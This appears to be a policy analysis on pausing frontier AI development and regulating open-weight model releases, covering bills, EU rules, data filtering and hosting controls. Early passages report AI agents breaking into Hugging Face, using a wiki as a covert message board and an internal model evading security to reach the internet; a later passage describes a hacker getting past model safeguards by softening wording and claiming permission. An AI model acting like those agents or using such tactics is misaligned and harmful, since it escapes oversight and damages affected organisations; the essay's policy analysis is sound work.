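
Several incidents in 2026 began inside a developer's own systems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, used a German software wiki as a message board, and got into a private Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. Removing every open-weight model from the internet would not have prevented these incidents.

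In his September essay, Amodei warns that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaves just as badly might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by one company's chief executive, and the damage so far has been small.

During a pause on training and internal use, the companies it binds cannot lose control of models they have not built or are not running. The danger returns when the pause ends, and it is smaller only if the companies have used the time well. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

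The benefit also depends on who else is near the frontier. In the example with an 18-month pause and d at 0, open-weight developers would have the most capable models from month 6 to month 18. The danger of losing control would then shift to companies outside the pause, which may take fewer precautions. A pause for this purpose therefore has the same limit of L / (1 − d), unless it covers those companies too.

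### The case for slowing only the leaders

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each frontier company, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he went further in November and called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is the part of his plan closest to a triggered pause.

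Amodei wrote in a reply to the investor Gavin Baker on X that Anthropic's preferred version of a slowdown would hold back the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He said this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers. He also supports testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier.

The exemption preserves the benefits of open models and leaves the government only a handful of companies to supervise. By design, it also shrinks the closed developers' lead, by 1 − d months for each month of pause. Once that lead is gone, the exempt developers become the leaders and the exemption defeats the pause. A law with this exemption therefore needs a rule for when a developer that is catching up loses it.

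### Why six weeks may buy only days

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is a small, voluntary version of such a pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend it beyond January if safety and security have not improved enough by then. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet.

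The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. Its median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, about a twentieth of the length of the delay. Lifland, who works there, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The figure is small because the delay doesn't stop research and development. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas and improving their methods, so the training run that starts in January can use six more weeks of research. The finished model may be late but better than it would have been. In the delay formula, P is how much later closed developers reach the next level. For Anthropic's delay, P is a few days, even though the training run starts six weeks late.

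The same group expects much more from measures that restrict research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. That share is 64 percent in the paper's example of a company's current use.

| Measure | Median or rough estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
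| 14-day wait before each new model helps with capability research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

The milestones differ, and Lifland says the waiting periods are highly uncertain. The 60-to-90-day estimate also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small model improvement. Still, those differences alone can't explain a range from days to a year. Restricting research appears to cause far more delay than postponing one training run.

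The estimate of two to three days is for a pause by Anthropic alone and does not show that an industry-wide pause would be useless. Multiplying it by the number of companies would not give the industry's figure, because a joint pause would also keep rivals from arriving first. If every company stopped pretraining but continued research, the delay might still be disappointing. If they stopped research too, P would be much closer to the full length of the pause. The estimate also excludes what Anthropic gains in security and alignment during the six weeks.

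OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal with a similar weakness. He suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and acknowledged that they would miss advances made outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider the idea good but weaker than other forms of pacing, partly because developers could game the measure.

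*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) outlines a pause that would temporarily ban any improvement in frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. The government could enforce the ban by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues think the government could do this with little preparation, and they regard it as a stopgap until gentler limits are ready.

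Some of the same people consider Amodei's whole approach too weak. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his group wants to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the safety standard Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

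Under the delay formula, closed developers with a six-month lag and d at 0.5 lose their lead after a year. This supports Lifland on one point, that a slowdown of many years would have to include the open-weight developers and the countries they work in.

### Whether a pause hands the lead to China

The most common objection is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones kept going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports this fear among both labs and policymakers. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by owning the open-weight models that everybody builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. He says China already leads on open weights, citing three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months.

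Leavy's complaint about open weights applies to rules that restrict their release, such as a requirement that a model have an owner who can withdraw it. The complaint is much weaker against a pause that doesn't restrict challengers. His worry about the race is harder to dismiss, because a long pause with a low d puts the unpaused developers ahead.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down anyway, because its main advantage is computing power, where he estimates it leads China by about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. At that speed, it could regain a lost six-month lead in about seven months. He adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier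 pace might lose less time than it seems to.

Amodei's argument is stronger for the national race than for misuse. An American company could regain its lead after a pause, but by then attackers might already have downloaded an open-weight model with the capabilities the pause was meant to delay. The argument also depends on China not obtaining many more chips. For this reason, he wants to control chip sales and act against distillation, which he has said could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls this contradictory, since Amodei also admits that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

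### Whether open models make restriction pointless

Uren goes further than the critics who worry about China. He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He argues that better security will matter more in that world than strict safeguards or export bans on frontier models.

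IFP agrees that restricting closed American models reduces risk only temporarily, but it considers the time gained valuable. It forecast that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's networks suggest that the forecast was about right, at least for network attacks. A hospital that can repair its systems in three months would benefit from a four-month delay.

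Uren is most persuasive about abilities that are already public, but his example weakens the case for releasing stronger closed models. The hacker in Addis Ababa ran more than 1,000 sessions with two closed models, which together flagged ten violations. He got past those by softening his wording and insisting that he had permission. If a closed model's safeguards are that easy to get around, releasing a stronger one gives attackers like him new abilities months before any open-weight developer would have. A release pause would keep those abilities from those attackers until an open-weight model caught up.

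## Deciding whether new open-weight releases are covered

If a pause covers only closed models, a company barred from selling access to its new model could publish the weights instead, which would create a greater risk of misuse than the launch the pause prevented. The rule therefore has to address new open-weight releases, even if the official wants to leave most of them unrestricted.

The official can exempt new open-weight releases, hold them to the same test as closed models or a stricter one, allow them only up to the level already public, or make developers wait and release them in stages. American companies argued publicly over this choice in July 2026.

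### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3's launch that month alarmed Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American ones. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the government not to restrict open weights. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon. Google and OpenAI were not among the original signatories but signed over the first weekend, while Anthropic did not sign.

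On economics, the signatories argued that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, that competition lowers costs, and that customers keep control of their data. On security, they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws. They also warned that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

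The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still rejected a prohibition and wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That demand is hard to reconcile with the admission, because nobody can recall the weights by the time the harm has been demonstrated. But they did not oppose testing, and they praised rigorous evaluation.

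Amodei replied three days later in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Developers would have to test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

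He also doubted that wide access favours defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence against that virus would take years even in the best case. The letter's examples came from software, where defenders can often repair the flaws they find. Both sides could be right about their own examples, so an official shouldn't assume that one rule suits both cyber and biological thresholds.

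Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* had already argued that the leading closed developers would gain most from a crackdown. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

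The other side had interests too, since wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune. Because both sides stand to gain, the effects of a mandatory test are a better guide than anyone's motives. A $2 million test would take 4 percent of a year's revenue from a company earning $50 million and 0.04 percent from one earning $5 billion. Exempting less capable models protects small developers for now, but as training gets cheaper, more of them will build models above any fixed capability threshold. The charge that testing favors large companies would be much weaker if a public institute such as CAISI did the testing at its own expense.

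### Exempting open-weight releases

Exempting new open-weight releases keeps all the benefits that the signatories describe, and in the United States it currently gives up little protection. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, so withholding Ergo would probably have denied attackers very little.

The harm from an exemption would come later, when an exempt developer published a model above the threshold. It would fall mostly on the people whose systems the model helped to attack. Paused companies would also lose customers to exempt rivals.

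An official who chooses this option should at least deny the exemption to companies already under the pause and to their affiliates. Even then, an exemption with no upper limit works only while no open-weight developer can reach the threshold.

### One test for open and closed models

The same test can produce very different results for open-weight and closed developers, depending on what it measures. If it measures ability with the safeguards off, open and closed models of equal ability get the same result. If it measures the risk that remains with safeguards on, a closed developer can pass by adding account checks and monitoring, which open-weight developers can't do.

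Amodei wants tests, rather than prior assumptions, to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. Either version is compatible with that. The ability test is better for a triggered pause because it matches the finding that starts the pause. It also gives closed developers no advantage, so it is easier to defend against the charge of protecting incumbents.

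This rule burdens both kinds of developer, but it doesn't affect their customers equally. A hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines can't switch to an older closed service while it waits for a better open-weight model. The rule's main weakness is that it applies the same pass mark to releases the developer can reverse and releases it can't.

### A stricter test because nobody can recall the weights

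Suppose a test has a 10 percent chance of missing a danger that would cause 100 units of damage a month. If a closed developer notices after a month and withdraws the model, the expected damage is 10 units. An open-weight model keeps causing additional damage until someone else publishes an equally dangerous one. If that takes six months, the expected damage is 60 units. To reduce it to 10, the test for the open-weight model could miss no more than 1.7 percent of such dangers.

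The case for strictness is therefore strong when a model is far ahead of other open-weight models, and weak when a rival will publish the same ability next month. It also depends on the closed developer noticing the misuse and acting on it, which the many successful jailbreaks of closed models give some reason to doubt.

A stricter test can mean a more thorough search for dangerous abilities or a lower threshold for holding a model back. The more thorough search is easier to justify. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say evaluators must test models under harmful tampering, such as the fine-tuning OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. A lower threshold would hold back models that nobody has found to be dangerous.

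Testing would burden open-weight developers and their users. A thorough fine-tuning test needs experts and a lot of computing, so a small developer might not be able to afford it. If the standard is so strict that no capable model can pass, the test becomes the ban that Amodei and the signatories both reject, and users may turn to foreign models that nobody has tested as carefully.

### Allowing releases up to the level already public

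Under this rule, a developer may publish a model that is no more dangerous than the best one already available for download. The rule applies the idea of marginal risk by stopping only releases that would give attackers something new. Most open-weight developers could carry on as before. The burden would fall on whichever developer was about to take the lead, and on its users.

The rule is stricter than Moonshot's stated aim, which allows an open-weight model to match the best closed one. It is looser than an absolute threshold, because it allows any number of dangerous models once one is public.

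Letting the permitted level rise with the strongest publicly available model has a weakness: people outside the rule can raise it. A foreign developer can do so by publishing a stronger model, or a thief by leaking a closed one. Companies also have a reason to let a rival publish first. Small increases can add up over several releases if the rule allows them, but most current tests are too imprecise to enforce a rule that allows none.

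### Requiring a delay or staged access

A developer could first offer the model through its own service, then give the weights to vetted testers, and publish them only after a fixed wait. Casper and colleagues recommend research into such staged releases because they let a developer notice unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still can. Moonshot and Z.ai have both published a model's weights weeks after launching it, so a short delay is practical.

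A delay still allows the eventual release and gives defenders some warning, but it puts open-weight developers further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights, so a 60-day wait would have nearly doubled the gap. A university group may also have no service on which to run the first stage.

Delaying a release is useful only if people can use the time to prepare defenses. Sixty days may be enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a new model can find, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. A fixed delay is therefore a reasonable rule for many cyber abilities but a poor one for biological weapons. A model that clearly crosses the threshold for biological weapons should stay unpublished until testing shows that the danger is gone.

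### What the bills and the EU rules say

The most detailed American text is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which representatives from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills as still in committee as the next Congress prepared to convene. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

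The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and does not exempt open-weight models. It treats publishing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" when the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that had offered the model only through its own service would need a new transparency report before or when it published the weights.

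That timing is a serious weakness for open-weight releases, because the government could receive the report after the first copies had been downloaded. The largest developers would be watched more closely. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk. A smaller open-weight developer would have no verifier. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), presents the focus on a handful of companies as a way to spare start-ups.

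The Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. An order could apply to particular channels of access or require particular safeguards. The Secretary could therefore let a company offer a model as a service with safeguards but forbid it to publish the weights, in effect setting a stricter rule for open release. To justify an order, the Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Crossing a capability threshold would not be enough by itself.

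The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves it unclear how existing open-weight models count. For weapons, it covers only assistance that is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a published model is publicly available, so a new model offering the same help creates no such risk. But another clause excludes public information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), which suggests that help from a published model doesn't qualify for the exclusion. Congress should settle this before passing the bill, because the developer's reading would permit releases that give as much help with weapons as public models already do.

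Another problem is that the bill would let the government raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Distillation produces capable models with much less computing than training from scratch, so a dangerous open-weight model could fall outside the bill.

The Senate has no public bill text to compare. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Stan, and the bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. The companies named as having such models were Google,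 Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unclear whether an open-weight model a few months behind theirs would be covered.

By 29 September, bipartisan AI safety talks in the Senate had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Other members of Congress want to promote open models. On 1 September, a House subcommittee passed a bill that would have the Commerce Department support the use of American open models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

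The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act, which exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Providers of open and closed models above the EU threshold must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

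They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. The Act's preamble says early notice matters especially for planned open releases, because compliance is harder to secure afterwards. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026. Only a restriction before publication could fully work for open weights. The Act is therefore closest to the option of one test for open and closed models, but a model that crosses a threshold does not automatically trigger a pause for other developers.

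### Rewarding safer open releases

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would give American companies reasons to publish safer models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) builds on closed developers' request for an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect them when they cooperate with competitors against security threats. Companies that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

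The proposal could fit a triggered pause well, because competitors who agree to slow down together may also need protection from antitrust law. The evaluation would have to take priority over the release schedule. If a company could lose its legal protection by missing a release date, both the company and the evaluator would be under pressure to pass a doubtful model. The companies may also refuse the bargain, since the institute itself says they keep even older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

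Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should lead in developing open-weight models whose safeguards are hard to remove. He wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars to developers, payable only when they deliver models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also wants agencies that benefit from running their own models to favour secure American open-weight models when they buy AI. He suggests that closed developers consider selling American open-weight developers the right to distil closed models.

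Hedlin adds that two countries with frontier open-weight models would find it easier to agree on common standards, because their commitments would be comparable. He likens sharing safety methods with China to American help with Soviet and Russian nuclear safety.

His plan would give ordinary users a better option, but attackers can still pick the most dangerous model available. A safer American model therefore reduces misuse only if other developers adopt its methods or stop publishing less safe models. Selling distillation rights could also bring open-weight models closer to the threshold during a pause. An official who supported such sales would need to exclude models that the pause covers.

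### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer might make an open release acceptable by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published in August 2025. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A keyword search flagged documents that might concern biological threats, and a small classifier trained to recognise such text then reviewed them. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

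The filtered models had little knowledge of the dangerous material but kept their other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text related to biological threats.

The attack was still small by the standards of a serious adversary. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the largest attack needed

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

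One modern AI chip can do that in less than a day. The experiment shows that filtering can stop a cheap attack on a small model, but not that it would stop the attacker OpenAI had in mind for gpt-oss, who could spend millions of dollars.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful when the material is hard to find, because an attacker who already has the documents can give them to the model and ask for help understanding them.

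Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to last best when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxicity. It is not yet known whether filtering can limit hacking skills without damaging defensive ones, and Moonshot's filtered model remained good at hacking. Filters also remove harmless documents, so researchers in the filtered field would get a worse model.

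In his reply, Amodei mentions another approach, modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio. It aims to gather dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can remove before publishing the rest. One training run could then produce a full version for vetted users and a reduced version for everyone else. In a related experiment, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. That is an improvement, but restoring the knowledge could still be easy if the standard method takes very little fine-tuning to reverse.

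Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, so an official should state the condition as a budget. For example, a release might pass if the institute's experts cannot bring the model over the threshold with $1 million of computing.

The budget needs a margin because the weights stay public while training gets cheaper. If the cost fell by two-thirds every year, a defence that cost $1 million to break at release would cost about $111,000 to break two years later. The official should estimate what the attack is likely to cost by the time other developers will have published the same ability, because the defence protects little after that.

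### One release under each rule

Suppose the threshold is completing a certain simulated network attack in 20 percent of attempts. The best published model succeeds 18 percent of the time, and a developer wants to publish one that succeeds 22 percent of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 86 percent chance of at least one success with the old model and a 92 percent chance with the new one.

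| Rule | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt open releases | Publish now | The attacker's chance rises to 92 percent at once |
| Same ability test for open and closed | Hold back | The attacker's chance stays at 86 percent |
| Stricter test, with harmful fine-tuning | Hold back | Same as above, but the test may show that the old model also crosses the threshold after fine-tuning |
| Up to the level already public | Hold back, unless the rule allows a margin of 4 points | With a margin, the next developer may ask to publish at 26 percent |
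| 60-day delay with staged access | Publish on day 60 | Defenders get two months before the chance rises |

To make these decisions, the institute must be able to tell 22 percent from 20 percent. Ten or twelve attempts, as in AISI's tests of the Kimi models, are far too few. The institute would need about 2,500 attempts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly failing a model that is exactly at the threshold. At $42 each, the cost of a successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run, those attempts would cost about $105,000, which a government can easily afford for an important release.

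Current and proposed laws would probably not stop this model's release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would struggle to show an imminent catastrophic risk when attackers can already get nearly the same help from a published model. In the EU, the developer could publish after evaluating the model and reducing its risks, unless the Commission asked it to withhold the model.

For this network attack, the delay is the best of the five decisions. Holding the model back indefinitely would keep attackers' success rate six percentage points lower, but it would also prevent everyone else from using the model. The delay gives defenders time to prepare and still lets the developer publish. It would no longer be the best decision if the new model succeeded 60 percent of the time, because attacks that now often fail could become reliable. The decision would also change if the test concerned a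 biological weapon that could kill many thousands of people, because six points of added risk would be far too much and 60 days wouldn't be enough to produce a defence.

The official can give open and closed models the same ability test, including harmful fine-tuning for any model whose weights the developer plans to publish. If an open-weight model is over a cyber threshold, its developer would wait 60 days to publish it if it was close to the level already public, and until the pause ends if it was far above. The official should fix that level on the day the pause begins, so that a developer can't cite the 22 percent model to justify publishing a 26 percent one. If somebody outside the rule publishes a 26 percent model in the meantime, holding back an equally capable domestic one will no longer protect anyone from this attack, and the official will have to raise the level.

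## Dealing with published copies and fine-tuned versions

Nobody can recall published weights, but a government can still make them harder to find, rent or run by putting pressure on download sites, hosting companies and businesses that use the model. Licences and the cost of hardware also limit access.

### Download sites

A site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page and block later uploads of files with the same digital fingerprints. But changing a single weight or converting a file to another format changes its fingerprint, so the block stops only people who make no effort to get around it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that copies also spread through torrents, which let users pass files directly to one another.

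The United States has tried to restrict published files before. In May 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted designs for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down because posting them might break arms export rules. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies appeared on file-sharing sites. In 2018 the government agreed to let the group post its designs again, but several states sued and a federal judge blocked the plan. The group's founder, Cody Wilson, then started selling the files to American customers. By 2020, other designers had released a more capable gun, the FGC-9, through a loose online network.

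Removing the files from the original site probably kept some casual visitors from getting them, but it did not stop anyone who searched for a copy or prevent people from making better designs.

Model files are much larger than gun designs, which helps a little because fewer people will keep a spare copy. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so downloading it at 100 megabits per second takes about 35 hours. A removal order still has to come very early, because a popular model can be downloaded many times within a day. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, or about 100,000 a day.

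### Hosting companies and licences

Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 run it on somebody else's computers. Some hosts run the model themselves and sell access to it. These hosts can see the requests, so a government could require them to check customers' identities, filter dangerous requests and close accounts, much as a closed developer does. Other companies rent out bare machines and usually don't know which model a customer has installed, but they do know who is paying for a server full of advanced AI chips.

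The effect of these duties would depend on how many attackers switch to another host. Suppose 80 of 100 attackers use American hosts, 15 use foreign hosts and 5 have their own machines. If filters at the American hosts stop nine in ten of the attackers there, they stop 72. If half of those 72 then move to a foreign host without filters, the duties stop only 36 of the original 100. That is still a large share, and legitimate customers can still use the model.

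Licences give developers some control over hosts. Kimi K3's licence permits use, modification and distribution. But a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. This condition does not apply to internal use, where a company keeps the model and its outputs to itself, according to TechInformed. Moonshot could use the separate agreements to require monitoring, although the hosts' customers might never see the terms.

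An attacker can ignore a licence, and a government can't enforce a private contract on Moonshot's behalf. But large American hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, which could make sanctions more effective. If the US government barred American companies from dealing with Moonshot, those hosts probably couldn't get that agreement, even though the weights are free to download.

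### Who can run Kimi K3 privately

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. It uses only about 103 billion of them for each token, but the set changes from token to token, so the computer has to keep the whole model in fast memory. The chip maker AMD (2026) loaded it on one server with eight of its MI355X chips, each with 288 gibibytes of memory. The weights took up about two-thirds of that memory, and AMD calculated that a conversation of a million tokens would also fit.

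Users commenting on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3 estimated what hardware to run it privately would cost. The cheapest suggestion was a cluster of 16 small desktop machines for about $100,000, though nobody in the discussion had yet run the model on one. Estimates for data-centre chips ranged from about $350,000 second-hand to $1.5 million. These are forum estimates, and some commenters corrected one another's arithmetic, but they give a reasonable idea of the scale.

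A lone hacker probably can't afford the hardware to run Kimi K3, but a successful criminal group can. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites US Justice Department figures linking the hacking group Scattered Spider to more than $100 million in ransom payments. Even the highest estimate for Kimi K3's hardware is 1.5 percent of $100 million. If a suitable server cost $40 an hour, renting it for a week would cost $6,720. The need for hardware stops many amateurs from running the model privately, but not organised criminals, large companies or governments.

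This barrier gets weaker as smaller models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models that could run on a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 matched frontier performance after 6 to 12 months. On Raschka's general measure, the closed frontier reached Kimi K3's level in about April 2026. If the pattern has held, a model that runs on one gaming chip will match Kimi K3's general ability between October 2026 and April 2027.

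That forecast may be too early for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. The finding is also more than a year old and does not cover hacking. An official can treat hardware as a useful barrier for the first months after a very large model comes out, but not for a pause of a year or more.

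### Barring businesses from using Chinese models

American officials had considered restricting Chinese open-weight models before Kimi K3. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Security agencies considered an advisory against using the laboratories' models. The White House considered an order requiring companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these efforts.

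The ideas returned in July 2026 after Kimi K3's launch. Officials considered sanctions and barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarised New York Times reporting. After technology companies protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

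In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

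The government could use its existing legal power under a Commerce Department programme for communications technology to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese services, as Just Security explains. In June 2024 the department used the programme to prohibit software from one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. In January 2025 the department used the programme against a whole category, connected vehicles from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control. A category-wide rule would suit AI better, because the department could use test results to decide which models and uses to restrict.

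But Amodei's objection, that legitimate businesses are unlikely to misuse the models, applies to both versions. A criminal willing to break into a hospital won't stop because the Commerce Department has prohibited the software. Semafor calls it futile to enforce a ban on open models.

Supporters of restrictions often worry instead about harm to the company using the model. Just Security cites research by the security firm CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model. When prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. A power company might reasonably refuse to use such a model. That risk would exist even if the model were useless to attackers, so it is a reason for purchasing standards and has little to do with a triggered pause.

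A ban would also be expensive for legitimate users. According to Tom's Hardware, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half with the help of Chinese open models. Security teams would also lose a tool for investigating attacks. When Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI break-in, it used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it said would usually take days.

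Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model onto the American market once it passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The government could withdraw permission if later tests found a problem. This would be fairer than a ban based on nationality, but it would still restrict only the companies that obey it. For a pause, imposing duties on companies that host models is more useful than banning businesses from using them, because some of the attackers use those hosts.

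### The "kill switch" bill

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends.

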